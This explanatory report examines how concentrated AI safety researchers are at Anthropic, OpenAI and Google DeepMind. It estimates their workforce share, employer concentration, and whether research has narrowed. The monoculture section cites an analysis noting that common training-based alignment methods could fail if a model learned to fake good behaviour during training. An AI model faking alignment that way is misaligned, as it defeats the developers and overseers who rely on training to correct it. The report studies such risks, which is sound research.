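# Concentration of AI safety researchers at a few frontier companies and its effects on the field

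## Who employs AI safety researchers, and how the companies came to hire them

AI safety research is meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. It includes work on alignment (trying to make AI systems do what their developers intend), interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a model), evaluations (testing what a model can do and how it behaves) and governance (the rules and institutions that might constrain developers). It isn't always clear what counts as safety research, because a technique that keeps a chatbot from ignoring its instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. Counts of safety researchers can therefore differ in whom they include, but the field is small by any count, with probably a little over a thousand full-time people in 2025.

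Many AI safety researchers work for frontier companies, which train the most capable general AI models. The main ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People in the field often call these companies "labs", though they are businesses that sell products.

Nonprofits employ another large group. METR, for instance, exists to evaluate frontier models. Universities house groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley, and governments have set up institutes, among them the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Then there are independent researchers such as Alex Altair, who recently recruited a team of his own called Dovetail. Some independents live on grants. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, supports individuals as well as nonprofits and universities, and has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since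 January 2024, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. (Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, an online publication about AI.)

People often move between these employers, so a researcher at a nonprofit may have learned the job at a frontier company. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded a nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center, and later became head of safety at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, and METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier companies.

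### From a fringe interest to company teams

For years, hardly anyone employed AI safety researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit, in 2000. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published a thought experiment about an AI that pursues making paperclips, with disastrous results for everyone. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Berkeley center in 2016. Most academics avoided the subject. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently they dismissed it as "very fringe".

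In the early 2010s, DeepMind offered people who worried about advanced AI more money, research time and prestige than a university could. OpenAI did much the same later in the decade. Jacob Hilton, who worked there from 2018 to 2023, remembers being fairly well insulated from the commercial side, with room for research that wasn't aimed at a product.

In 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, reportedly because they thought OpenAI had become too commercial after a $1 billion deal with Microsoft. People unhappy with one frontier company's attitude to safety had started another, which set something of a pattern. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher at OpenAI, resigned over safety concerns in May 2024, around the time OpenAI dissolved the team he had helped to lead, and joined Anthropic within the month.

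The field grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, from perhaps 400 full-time people that year to nearly three times as many in 2025. Company safety teams grew too, and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Some researchers also leave the companies. Benton (2026), for example, announced a move from Anthropic to METR in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*.

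### What draws researchers to the companies

Speed explains much of why safety researchers left universities or never went there. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, complained to Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in this field. But nonprofits are fast too, so speed doesn't explain why so many people chose a company over a nonprofit. The explanation has to be something that only the companies have, or have much more of.

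The most obvious reason researchers join the companies is access to models. Developers keep their strongest systems closed, so outsiders can usually only send prompts and read the answers, while insiders may be able to inspect a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) or watch it during training. Krueger says many researchers feel they have to be in industry to work on state-of-the-art models. This belief affects where people apply, although it is somewhat exaggerated, since some company employees report having little more access than academics do.

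Training a frontier model in 2025 took upwards of 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic, and hundreds of millions of dollars. The gap in computing power between companies and universities had opened well before then. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They took 2012 as the turning point, because a neural network trained on GPUs won a major image-recognition contest that year, and used conferences outside AI to estimate how publishing would have gone without that shock. Large technology firms published 44 more papers a year per AI conference than estimated, and universities ranked 201st to 300th in the world published 14 fewer. The firms also had better data and more money, so chips don't explain the whole difference. But Ahmed and Wahed found that the firms published most heavily in deep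 learning, where chips matter most.

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found that the academic share of the notable models that used the most computing power for their time fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% by the early 2020s. Industry teams at a leading 2021 conference reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams' hardware.

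How much this matters for safety research depends on the question being studied. Many safety experiments need a capable model but far less hardware than it takes to train one, and academics increasingly use models that companies release openly. But a researcher who wants to test whether a method still works on the strongest closed model cannot do so, however many chips the university buys.

Pay is the easiest cause to measure, at least for AI researchers in general. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) matched researchers' publications to US Census employment records to find the earnings of 42,000 AI researchers. Between 2001 and 2021, earnings at the top 1% level rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry and from $301,000 to $392,000 in academia, in 2015 dollars. A few people have since received far larger offers. *Academia and the "AI Brain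 Drain"* (2026), published on Schneier on Security, mentions a reported Meta package of $250 million over four years for a single researcher. None of these figures is specific to safety staff. Transformer puts the average computer science PhD stipend at roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Comparing a trainee with a professional is slightly unfair, but it is the comparison a new graduate faces.

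Finally, some researchers join the companies because they want their results used. In late 2025 Joe Carlsmith, who had written about AI risk at Open Philanthropy since 2019, left to help Anthropic write the document setting out how its model Claude should behave. One reason he gives in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) is the chance to work closely with the people most likely to put alignment methods into practice. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026), a strong critic of the companies, urges safety-minded staff to quit but concedes that insiders have vastly more information and resources than the public. Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded a nonprofit called LawZero in 2025 as an alternative, and says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. If money on that scale keeps coming, the companies'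 advantage in pay and computing power could shrink, but outside researchers would not necessarily gain access to the companies' closed models.

### The wider move from universities to industry

The safety researchers who joined companies are a small part of a larger movement of AI researchers from academia to industry. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues made an early attempt to measure this movement in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), which is now mainly of historical interest. They tracked 60,701 AI researchers between 2000 and 2020 through the affiliations on their papers. About 8% had moved from academia to industry, 3% had been in industry throughout, and the other 89% had stayed in academia. Elite universities lost the most people. At the top five institutions in the ranking they used, 25% of AI researchers' job moves were into industry.

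They also modelled which academics leave for industry. With only basic controls, such as seniority and field of study, academics with a deep learning paper moved at a rate about 76% higher than those without one (the coefficient is 0.568, and e^0.568 ≈ 1.76). The difference fell to about 19% after they added citations, output and co-author networks. A good part of the apparent demand for deep learning was therefore demand for well-cited researchers who happened to work on it.

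The 8% share of movers is probably too low, because researchers who stop publishing drop out of data built on publications, and people who join companies publish less. Akcigit and colleagues avoided this problem by using payroll records, and found that 48% of US AI researchers worked in industry in 2001 and 68% in 2019. After moving permanently from academia to industry, researchers wrote 65% fewer papers a year on average. The drop may be smaller for safety researchers, since company safety teams share a good deal of their work openly.

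The 68% figure is hard to apply to AI safety because Akcigit and colleagues count every employer outside colleges and universities as industry. They would count a researcher who leaves Berkeley for the nonprofit METR as having gone to industry, just like one who leaves for OpenAI.

*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) looks more directly at hiring by a few dominant employers. In its data on about 150,000 computer science researchers, the share of PhDs working in academia three years after graduating fell from around 61% to 47% between 2005 and 2020, while the share at six big technology firms (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) rose from 5% to 11%. The paper also compares first-time authors whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar authors whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving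 to a big firm by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the following two, with the largest effect among students and postdocs. So the firms recruit early and use publications to choose whom to hire. The six firms include Google DeepMind, as part of Alphabet, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

The most recent figures, however, show some movement toward academia. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from the university's AI institute, reports that industry hired 280 new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada in 2022 and 288 in 2024, while academia's hires rose from 79 to 145. Industry's share of those who went into academia, government or industry fell from 77% to 65%, which Stanford HAI takes as a challenge to the idea of a brain drain. The challenge is fair for new graduates, but companies still hired about twice as many of them as universities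 did, and a count of first jobs leaves out the experienced people whom companies hire away later.

None of these studies separates safety researchers from other researchers. They make it plausible that the same forces affect safety work, but they don't measure what share of that work the frontier companies do.

### Why the field can lose when individuals choose well

People who worry about this concentration suspect four effects:

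- Research may narrow into a monoculture, in which most researchers pursue a few similar approaches and one shared mistake can defeat many of them.
- The companies' priorities may set the agenda, so that questions of no use to a developer, or embarrassing to one, get little attention.
- There may be too few independent evaluators and critics, meaning people outside the developers who can reach an unwelcome conclusion and publish it.
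- The field may be so exposed to one company that a single decision there, such as cutting a team or withdrawing access, sets back a large part of the work.

There is at least a precedent for research narrowing in the wider AI field. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites earlier studies in which research with industry involvement focused increasingly on a limited number of tasks and methods.

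Carlsmith names several of these worries, including groupthink, reluctance to criticise Anthropic and over-exposure to one point of failure. He calls them real, but he joined Anthropic anyway because he judged that his particular work would do more good there. A toy calculation shows why these two positions are consistent.

Suppose 60 safety researchers work outside the companies, and each could do work worth 9 units there or 10 units inside a company. Suppose also that the company teams share a mistaken assumption that will do 200 units of damage if no outsider notices it, and that each outsider has an independent 5% chance of noticing. The chance that all 60 miss it is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. If one of them joins a company, the chance rises to about 4.85%. The move adds 1 unit of value and roughly half a unit of expected damage, so it looks worth making.

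Now suppose fifty people make the same move for the same reason. The gain is 50 units. But the chance that everyone misses the mistake is now 0.95^10, about 60%, and the expected cost comes to about 110 units. Each of the fifty reasoned correctly from the situation they saw, and the field is still some 60 units worse off. (With these numbers the balance tips once about 45 outsiders are left. Someone deciding whether to go has no easy way of knowing that.)

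The numbers are invented, and assuming independence favours the outsiders. Transformer describes a field whose members often share donors, training programmes and even houses, so they may well overlook the same things. The difference can also favour the companies. Carlsmith counts having more colleagues working on the same problems as a benefit of concentration, and this benefit also comes from the group rather than from any one hire. If a company can easily fill a vacancy with someone just as good, one person's refusal changes very little inside it, but a refusal by most of the qualified people would change a lot.

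## Estimating what share of the workforce the companies employ

In the toy calculation, the loss to the field depended on how many safety researchers stayed outside the companies. Nobody knows that number for the real field. The published figures allow estimates of the three main companies' share of safety researchers from 10% to 42%, mostly because people disagree about which jobs count as safety work.

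Concentration here means the share of all safety researchers who work for the companies. The best-known press figure instead measures the share of a company's own staff who work on safety, which is perhaps 3 or 4%. The companies' share of all safety researchers is much bigger, because they employ thousands of people and the whole field is about the size of a secondary school.

### How to make a count

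Any count needs a rule about who qualifies. Under a strict rule, only people who spend their working time on technical research such as alignment or interpretability count. A looser rule also includes red-teamers (who attack a model to find its weaknesses), trust-and-safety staff (who deal with people misusing a product) and policy staff. Both rules are defensible, but the same rule has to apply inside and outside the companies. This is difficult because a ten-person nonprofit usually lists its whole staff and their job titles on a web page, while a company with several thousand employees doesn't. Whoever counts the company's staff therefore has to use other evidence and can easily end up applying a different rule.

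The second step is to list the employers. Every employer missing from the list makes the three companies' share look bigger than it is.

The next step is to estimate how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) each employer has working on safety. One FTE is one person's full-time work, so a professor who spends half the week on safety counts as 0.5. An employer's share is its FTEs divided by the total for the field, and the companies' share is the sum for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

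The last step is to repeat the calculation with different answers to the doubtful questions. Because the numbers are so uncertain, the range of results is more useful than any single result.

### McAleese's count of safety organisations

The most detailed public count is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), which updates an earlier count from 2022. It estimates about 600 FTEs in technical safety research and 500 in non-technical work (policy, governance and advocacy). The 2022 estimates were about 300 and 100.

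He listed organisations, looked at each one's team page, staff LinkedIn profiles and research output, and then settled on a number by what he calls an intuitive guess. For the companies, he relied partly on published research agendas, estimating how many people the work would take. He included teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability.

The technical table lists 66 active employers with a total of 604 FTEs. The largest is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, with 50. Anthropic has 40, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, which together make 85 FTEs, or about 14% of the total. METR has 31, about twice as many as OpenAI, and Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools, has 29.

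Including the non-technical table lowers the three companies' share to about 10% (105 of 1,093 FTEs). That table lists 489 FTEs at 45 organisations, with only 20 at the three companies (10 at OpenAI and 10 at Google DeepMind). It has no entry for Anthropic, which surely employs some non-technical safety staff.

These shares are lower than most people in the field would guess, and several readers objected that the company numbers looked wrong. One thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Raising the count to 40 would by itself bring the companies' share of the technical field to only 15%. Another reader was surprised at how small the numbers were for both Anthropic and Google DeepMind. McAleese conceded that he could be underestimating them, since both had grown quickly, and that he might have missed large numbers of company staff who work on safety some of the time.

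Another objection is that the table may undercount researchers overall. McAleese first estimated that there were fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, then revised this to more than 100. A commenter suggested that each new count finds people who had already been working on safety for years, and that if this pattern continues, the 2025 total is too low by 50 to 100%. Part of the revision comes from the new model, which gives every organisation its present size for every year since its founding. For example, it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, when the company was new. This inflates the early years but doesn't affect the 2025 total. However, McAleese also added organisations that he had missed the first time, and he has probably missed some again.

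An undercount of the whole field doesn't change the companies' share if it affects everyone equally. What matters is whether he undercounted the companies more than the rest. Suppose the true size of the company teams is r times as far above McAleese's figure as the true size of everyone else. The share is then

85r / (85r + 519)

where 519 is the number of technical FTEs outside the three companies. With r = 1 this gives 14%, with r = 2 it gives 25%, and with r = 3 it gives 33%. For the companies to employ half the technical field, r would have to be about 6.

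It is quite likely that r is above 1. An outsider who counts a ten-person nonprofit's staff from its team page can be off by two or three people, but an estimate of a company's team from its published papers could be off by a factor of two or more. Papers are especially unreliable for this because the companies differ in what they release. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* suggests that OpenAI sets a higher bar for its blog posts than Anthropic does, so the figure of 15 for OpenAI is the least reliable.

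*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. These departures make a small safety team at OpenAI a year later less implausible, provided "safety" means this kind of long-range work and not everything the company does to keep its products from causing harm.

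### The Bloomberg tally, and why it doesn't match

In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated how many people the leading companies employ to make AI safe, and thought they might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Most of the column is behind a paywall, so the figures here come second-hand from Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a news summary. It lists about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4%.

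Mentat also puts xAI's safety team at two or three people and OpenAI's at about 200, without making clear whether these figures come from Olson too. If they do, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them. There is no published split of that 170, so the company-by-company picture remains patchy:

| Company | McAleese 2025, technical | McAleese 2025, non-technical | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|
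| Anthropic | 40 | no entry | part of the remaining 170 or so |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 | more than 40, according to a commenter; part of the remaining 170 or so |
| OpenAI | 15 | 10 | about 200, according to Mentat |
| xAI | no entry | no entry | 2 or 3, according to Mentat |

Removing xAI from the 373 changes almost nothing, so the figure can stand for the three main companies.

The simplest estimate replaces the 85 in McAleese's table with 373 and keeps the other 519 FTEs, which gives the companies 373 of 892, or 42%. The two counts are about half a year apart, and the number of FTEs outside the companies probably grew in that time. If it grew at 21% a year, the rate in McAleese's model for the technical field, it would have reached about 570 by March 2026, and the companies' share would still be 40%.

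The problem with the 42% is how safety jobs are defined. For OpenAI, the two sources give 15 and about 200, a gap too wide for half a year of hiring to explain, so they must be counting different jobs. McAleese looked for teams that do technical safety research full-time. Olson wrote about safety-oriented roles, and the harms her column opens with include ordinary errors and effects on users' mental health. Someone who works on how a chatbot responds to distressed users would plausibly be in her tally but would not be in McAleese's technical table. Mentat similarly objects that alignment research, red-teaming, trust and safety, and policy are different jobs, and that nobody has said which of them the 373 includes.

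So the 42% counts the companies' staff by a generous rule and everyone else by a strict one. Applying the generous rule to both would be fairer. McAleese's non-technical table lists 469 FTEs outside the three companies, and adding them to the 519 gives 988. The companies' share is then 373 of 1,361, or about 27%.

| Who counts at the companies | Who counts elsewhere | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|
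| Technical and non-technical staff, McAleese (105) | Technical and non-technical staff (988) | 10% |
| Technical staff, McAleese (85) | Technical staff (519) | 14% |
| Olson's tally (373) | Technical and non-technical staff (988) | 27% |
| Olson's tally (373) | Technical staff only (519) | 42% |

Even the 27% figure probably undercounts people outside the companies slightly. If the 373 includes people who handle abuse of a product, the outside count should include people who do the same job at other technology firms, and neither of McAleese's tables has them. But most people who worry about concentration don't mean that kind of work and would rather exclude it from both counts, which would require knowing what work the 373 do.

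### How concentrated the employers are

The companies' combined share doesn't show whether the rest of the field works for a few large employers or many small ones. Economists usually measure this with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared shares of all employers:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

H is 1 if one employer has everybody and close to 0 if a great many employers have a few people each. Squaring the shares gives large employers extra weight. The index is easier to interpret as the effective number of employers, 1/H. Four employers with a quarter of the workforce each give H = 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 and an effective number of 4. If one of the four has 70% and the others have 10% each, H is 0.52 and the effective number falls to 1.9, so the field is about as concentrated as if it had two equal employers.

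The squares of the 66 FTE figures in McAleese's technical table add up to 11,816, and the square of their total is 604² = 364,816. Dividing the first by the second gives H ≈ 0.032 and an effective number of about 31, so the field is not concentrated by this measure. The three companies together account for less than a quarter of H, and the UK AI Security Institute alone accounts for almost as much.

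Olson's tally changes the effective number of employers more than it changes the companies' share. With OpenAI at 200 people, xAI at 3, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind at 170 combined, the effective number is about 12.5 if the last two are the same size and about 10 in the extreme case where one of them has all 170. However the 170 are divided, the larger company teams cut the effective number by more than half.

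This still assumes that employers are independent of one another, although many share donors and training programmes, and the companies face common commercial pressures. As an extreme test, one can treat the companies as a single employer. The effective number then drops from 31 to about 22 with McAleese's numbers, which is still comfortable, and to about 5 with Olson's tally.

Whether to count the companies separately or together depends on the danger being considered. Anthropic and OpenAI compete, and a decision at one doesn't bind the other, so separate counts make sense for a danger such as one company closing its team. The combined count is closer to the truth for a danger that both companies share because they are developers with products to sell.

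### What a headcount leaves out

A headcount gives a first-year doctoral student the same weight as someone who directs a research programme. The companies probably have more influence than their headcount suggests, because the field is short of experienced researchers and company staff mentor and co-author a good deal of work that outsiders lead. If senior people count double, and half of the companies' researchers are senior compared with a fifth of everyone else, the companies' share of McAleese's technical field rises from 14% to 17%. These proportions are only an illustration, but one would have to weight senior people very heavily before seniority changed the estimate as much as the choice between McAleese's numbers and Olson's does.

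Part-time work could matter more. If 400 engineers at a company each spend a tenth of their time on safety, they do 40 FTEs of safety work, as much as McAleese lists for all of Anthropic, but a count of safety researchers would include none of them. The same thing happens at universities, where a professor may write one paper on the robustness of language models and the next on making them faster.

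University researchers are the largest group these lists are likely to miss. McAleese's technical table has about 130 FTEs in 16 university groups, most of them already well known to people who follow AI safety. Yet most of the safety papers at the main machine learning conferences in 2026 had no visible tie to any known safety organisation or funder. Many of the people who wrote them presumably don't call themselves AI safety researchers, and some of the papers have little to do with serious harm from advanced AI. If there are really twice as many academic FTEs as the table lists, the companies' share falls from 14% to 12%. If the company teams are also three times as large as McAleese thought, the share is 28%.

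China is nearly absent from the tables. The only plainly Chinese group in the technical table is Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. The non-technical table has a few more Chinese organisations, including the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance with 5. A country with so many AI researchers almost certainly has more than 10 people working on technical safety. Adding another 100 would reduce the combined share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind from 14% to 12%. But some of the missing people may well work for Chinese developers, so adding them could raise the share of the field that works for AI developers in general.

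The companies are almost the only employers for research that needs inside access to a closed frontier model, even if they employ a small part of the field as a whole.

### Where new researchers go

Any estimate of the companies' share can soon be out of date, because the field changes quickly. The share will rise if the companies take more than their present share of net new jobs, and fall if they take less. If the technical field keeps growing at 21% a year, and the companies start from 14% and take half of all net new jobs, their share will be about 20% after one year and 25% after two. Even at that rate, they would need about four years to employ a third of the field.

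Data on where graduates of training programmes work would be very useful for this estimate. MATS, the mentoring programme, reports that about 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and that about 10% founded a safety organisation. The 80% figure doesn't separate jobs at the companies from other jobs, so it shows that the programme supplies the field but not which part of it. The 10% figure is a little more informative, because each new organisation adds an employer outside the companies. One of these organisations is Apollo Research, which has 19 FTEs in McAleese's table.

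There are now far more trainees than jobs. Safety fellowships may turn out 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, about twice as many as worked in the whole field when McAleese counted it. At 21% growth, the technical field would add only about 130 jobs in a year. Even if it grows several times faster, most fellows will not get a full-time safety research job soon. Who gets to do safety research then depends less on where graduates want to work than on which employers have the money and senior staff to take them on. This could favour the companies, though a funder that paid for 100 positions at nonprofits and universities would change the totals noticeably.

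Job postings also indicate where the companies are heading. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, examined the open roles at the leading companies in early March 2026. Research of every kind made up 12% of the openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, and safety had no separate category. Sales and related work had become the largest category at both companies, rising over the previous year from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI.

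The number of openings is smaller than one might expect of companies this size. OpenAI had 21 openings connected with designing its own chips, which made up 3% of its total. That implies roughly 700 openings, about 50 of them in research. If each advertisement led to one hire, OpenAI would add around 50 researchers, only some of whom would work on safety. But a single advertisement can lead to ten hires or to none, as Denain and Hutcheson warn, and companies also recruit well-known researchers without advertising. The postings are better evidence of the mix of work at each company than of how many people it will hire. Safety staff may well become a smaller fraction of each company even if the companies continue to employ the same fraction of the field, or a larger one.

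According to Mentat, OpenAI was planning in March to nearly double its total staff during 2026. If its safety staff also doubled, from 200 to 400, and the safety workforce outside the companies grew by a fifth, the companies' share under the generous rule would rise from 27% to about 33%. That estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, because so much of the hiring was for sales.

### The second half of 2026

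Nobody seems to have published a new count of the whole field in the second half of 2026, and changes at OpenAI have made such a count harder. In February the company dissolved its Mission Alignment group, which it had set up in 2024 after closing an earlier team, and moved the six members to various research and product teams. Later its chief research officer, Mark Chen, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, a former head of alignment who became vice-president of research and safety. *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (苗, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, describes this as folding safety into frontier model development. Chen said he made the change so that safety staff would be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models and releases.

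A change like this makes safety researchers harder to count. If the six people from Mission Alignment still work on safety, a count based on safety teams would wrongly omit them. If they now work on improving products, a count of everyone under a vice-president of "research and safety" would wrongly include them, along with many others. The number could rise or fall by a large factor with no change in the amount of safety research.

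Departures are easier to follow, at least for senior people. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems team, left in July 2026, the sixth senior safety figure to go in two years. 苗 lists four earlier departures: Andrea Vallone followed Jan Leike to Anthropic, and Miles Brundage and Steven Adler went on to nonprofit work. Four people are far too few for a percentage. But moves such as Leike's don't change the three companies' combined share, so OpenAI could have high turnover with very little change in how many safety researchers work outside the companies.

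A defensible estimate for the end of 2026 is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ between 15% and 35% of the technical safety research workforce, with about a quarter as the best single guess. The low end is McAleese's count with a small correction for Google DeepMind. The high end assumes he undercounted the company teams about three times as badly as everyone else, which is possible for teams that an outsider can see only through their papers. Including policy and product-safety staff, both at the companies and elsewhere, puts the share in the upper half of the same range. A share of 42% requires counting company staff and everyone else by different rules, and a majority would require company research teams about six times as large as McAleese found, with no undercount anywhere else.

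## Testing whether safety research has narrowed to a few approaches

Testing whether safety research has narrowed requires looking at what researchers work on as well as where they work. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ about a quarter of technical safety researchers, that quarter could be working on a wide range of ideas, and the rest could be working on similar ones. The published evidence is fairly good for the three companies between 2022 and mid-2024, when most of their safety papers fell into a few categories. It is much weaker on whether the field has narrowed over time and whether the companies caused any narrowing.

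### When variety helps and when it doesn't

Pursuing fewer approaches could lower the field's chance of making advanced AI safe, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose researchers are pursuing four approaches, each with a 20% chance of working, and only one needs to work. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that all four fail is 0.8^4, or about 41%. The chance that at least one works is therefore about 59%, compared with 20% if researchers pursue only one.

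Now suppose there is a 50% chance that all four share a flaw that defeats every one of them, and that without the flaw each has a 40% chance of working. Each approach still has a 20% chance overall, so anyone who assessed them one at a time would notice nothing wrong. But the chance that at least one works falls to

0.5 × (1 − 0.6^4) ≈ 44%

Adding more approaches that share the flaw doesn't help much. A fifth would raise the chance that at least one works to 46%, and no number of them could raise it above 50%. An unrelated fifth approach would help slightly more even if it had only a 5% chance of working, and with a 20% chance it would raise the total to 55%.

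This result depends a good deal on the 50% chance of a shared flaw, which is a made-up figure. If that chance is only 5%, and each approach still has a 20% chance of working overall, the chance that at least one works is 58%, almost the same as for independent approaches. People who worry about a research monoculture therefore need a reason to think today's approaches could fail together.

Dung and Mai (2025) offer one test in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They judged which of seven conditions might defeat each of seven alignment techniques. Three of the cheapest techniques had nearly the same weaknesses. These were reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer; a variant in which an AI does the rating; and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor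 trains a stronger model. All three could fail if, for example, a model learned early on to fake good behaviour during training, or if judging an answer turned out nearly as hard as producing one. They share so many weaknesses because they all fit the standard way of training a chatbot, which is also why they are cheap.

Techniques that avoid most of these weaknesses tend to have greater practical drawbacks. Scientist AI, proposed by Bengio and colleagues, would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own. Dung and Mai expect such systems to be much less capable than ordinary ones for the foreseeable future, and doubt that companies in a race would accept this limitation. Their analysis, which they call exploratory, is based on reasoning about the techniques, without experiments. It makes a shared flaw plausible but doesn't estimate its probability.

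Variety also has a drawback, because people who work on a poor approach aren't working on a good one. When one approach is clearly the best, it is better for the field to concentrate on it. Suppose one approach has a 60% chance of working if the whole field works on it, and a 30% chance if a quarter of the field does. Three other approaches each have a 3% chance with a quarter of the field. The chance of at least one success is then 36% if researchers split evenly among the four approaches, and 60% if they all work on the first.

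It is hard to know which approach is most promising. Deep learning's key ideas date from the 1950s and 1980s, as Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022) recount in *A narrowing of AI research?*, but the hardware and data to use them at scale only arrived in the 2010s. Moving every AI researcher onto the method that looked most promising in 1990 might well have moved them away from neural networks. But once deep learning had started to work, the researchers who switched to it built the most capable AI systems that exist. Safety researchers have had no equivalent of the 2012 image-recognition contest, which deep learning won, to show them which approach works best.

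### How to measure narrowing

Showing that safety research has narrowed requires measuring it at two or more times with the same categories. A single count can only show that research is concentrated in a few approaches.

The result also depends on the definition of diversity. Klinger and colleagues distinguish the number of topics, how evenly papers are spread across them, and how much the topics differ. The effective number, which the previous section used for employers, can also be calculated for topics, but it reflects only the first two. A field split equally among RLHF and two close variants has an effective number of 3. So does a field split equally among RLHF, interpretability and mathematical proofs of safety, although that field is surely more diverse.

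The Rao-Stirling index deals with this by taking every pair of topics and weighting it by the distance between them:

D = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of topics i and j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them. Klinger and colleagues treat two topics as close if they often appear in the same papers. They also use an index devised by the economist Martin Weitzman, which adds up distances and ignores shares, so a topic with ten papers counts as much as one with ten thousand.

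Neither index measures whether two approaches would fail for the same reason, the factor that matters most in the four-approach model. Two topics that rarely appear in the same paper can still depend on the same false assumption.

### What happened in AI research at large

Klinger and colleagues applied these measures to the AI papers in a large public preprint collection, up to August 2020. Software sorted the papers into about 560 topics by the words in their abstracts. On the evenness measures and the Rao-Stirling index, diversity rose strongly after 2012, then stalled from 2017. It had begun to fall in some versions of the analysis, but not all, so it is safer to say that diversity stalled.

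They then compared papers that had at least one company author with all other papers. Because a larger set of papers tends to cover more topics, they repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015 from each group. The company papers were less diverse on every measure.

A regression on 188 organisations gave a less clear result. It produced 18 estimates of how companies differ from other organisations, one for each combination of measure and model. Companies were narrower in 15 of them, but only five of those 15 estimates were statistically significant at the 5% level (the published table puts asterisks on all 18). The narrowest organisations included Google and Microsoft, but also MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon. Smaller and less famous universities seem to have contributed more of the variety.

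Papers with a company author also received about twice as many citations as others, even after controlling for topic and year. A narrow company agenda could spread through those citations, though Klinger and colleagues didn't show that it does. *Towards Industrial Convergence* comes a little closer to showing this. In its sample of about 9,250 papers with published code, academic papers covered a wider range of topics than industry papers, and papers by mixed teams resembled industry papers. One company co-author may be enough to shift a project towards companies' interests, or academics who already share those interests may be more likely to find company co-authors.

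If industry research were becoming insular, we would expect industry papers to cite mostly one another. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias* (Gnewuch et al., 2025) looks for this pattern in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. It groups the papers by the funding they acknowledge (industry, public or nonprofit, or none) and calculates the share of each group's citations that go to industry-funded papers.

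Industry-funded papers cited one another only about 2 percentage points more than the average for all groups. Publicly funded papers and unfunded papers each had a stronger bias towards citing their own group, which is hard to reconcile with the "greater insularity" in the title. Other differences were also small. Industry-funded papers made 77% of their citations to ten fields, compared with 75% for papers with other funding and 72% for unfunded papers. Industry-funded papers cited work that was 4.8 years old on average, compared with 5.0 years for unfunded papers.

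The method may miss some of the effect because the data end in 2022 and a paper by company staff that acknowledges no funding would presumably count as unfunded. Still, the result is some evidence against a closed circle.

The stall in diversity is also hard to interpret as a failure. The companies were narrow because they had committed to deep learning, which worked well for building capable systems. That doesn't show whether a similarly narrow focus would serve safety research, and most of the papers in these studies are not about safety.

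### What the companies published about safety

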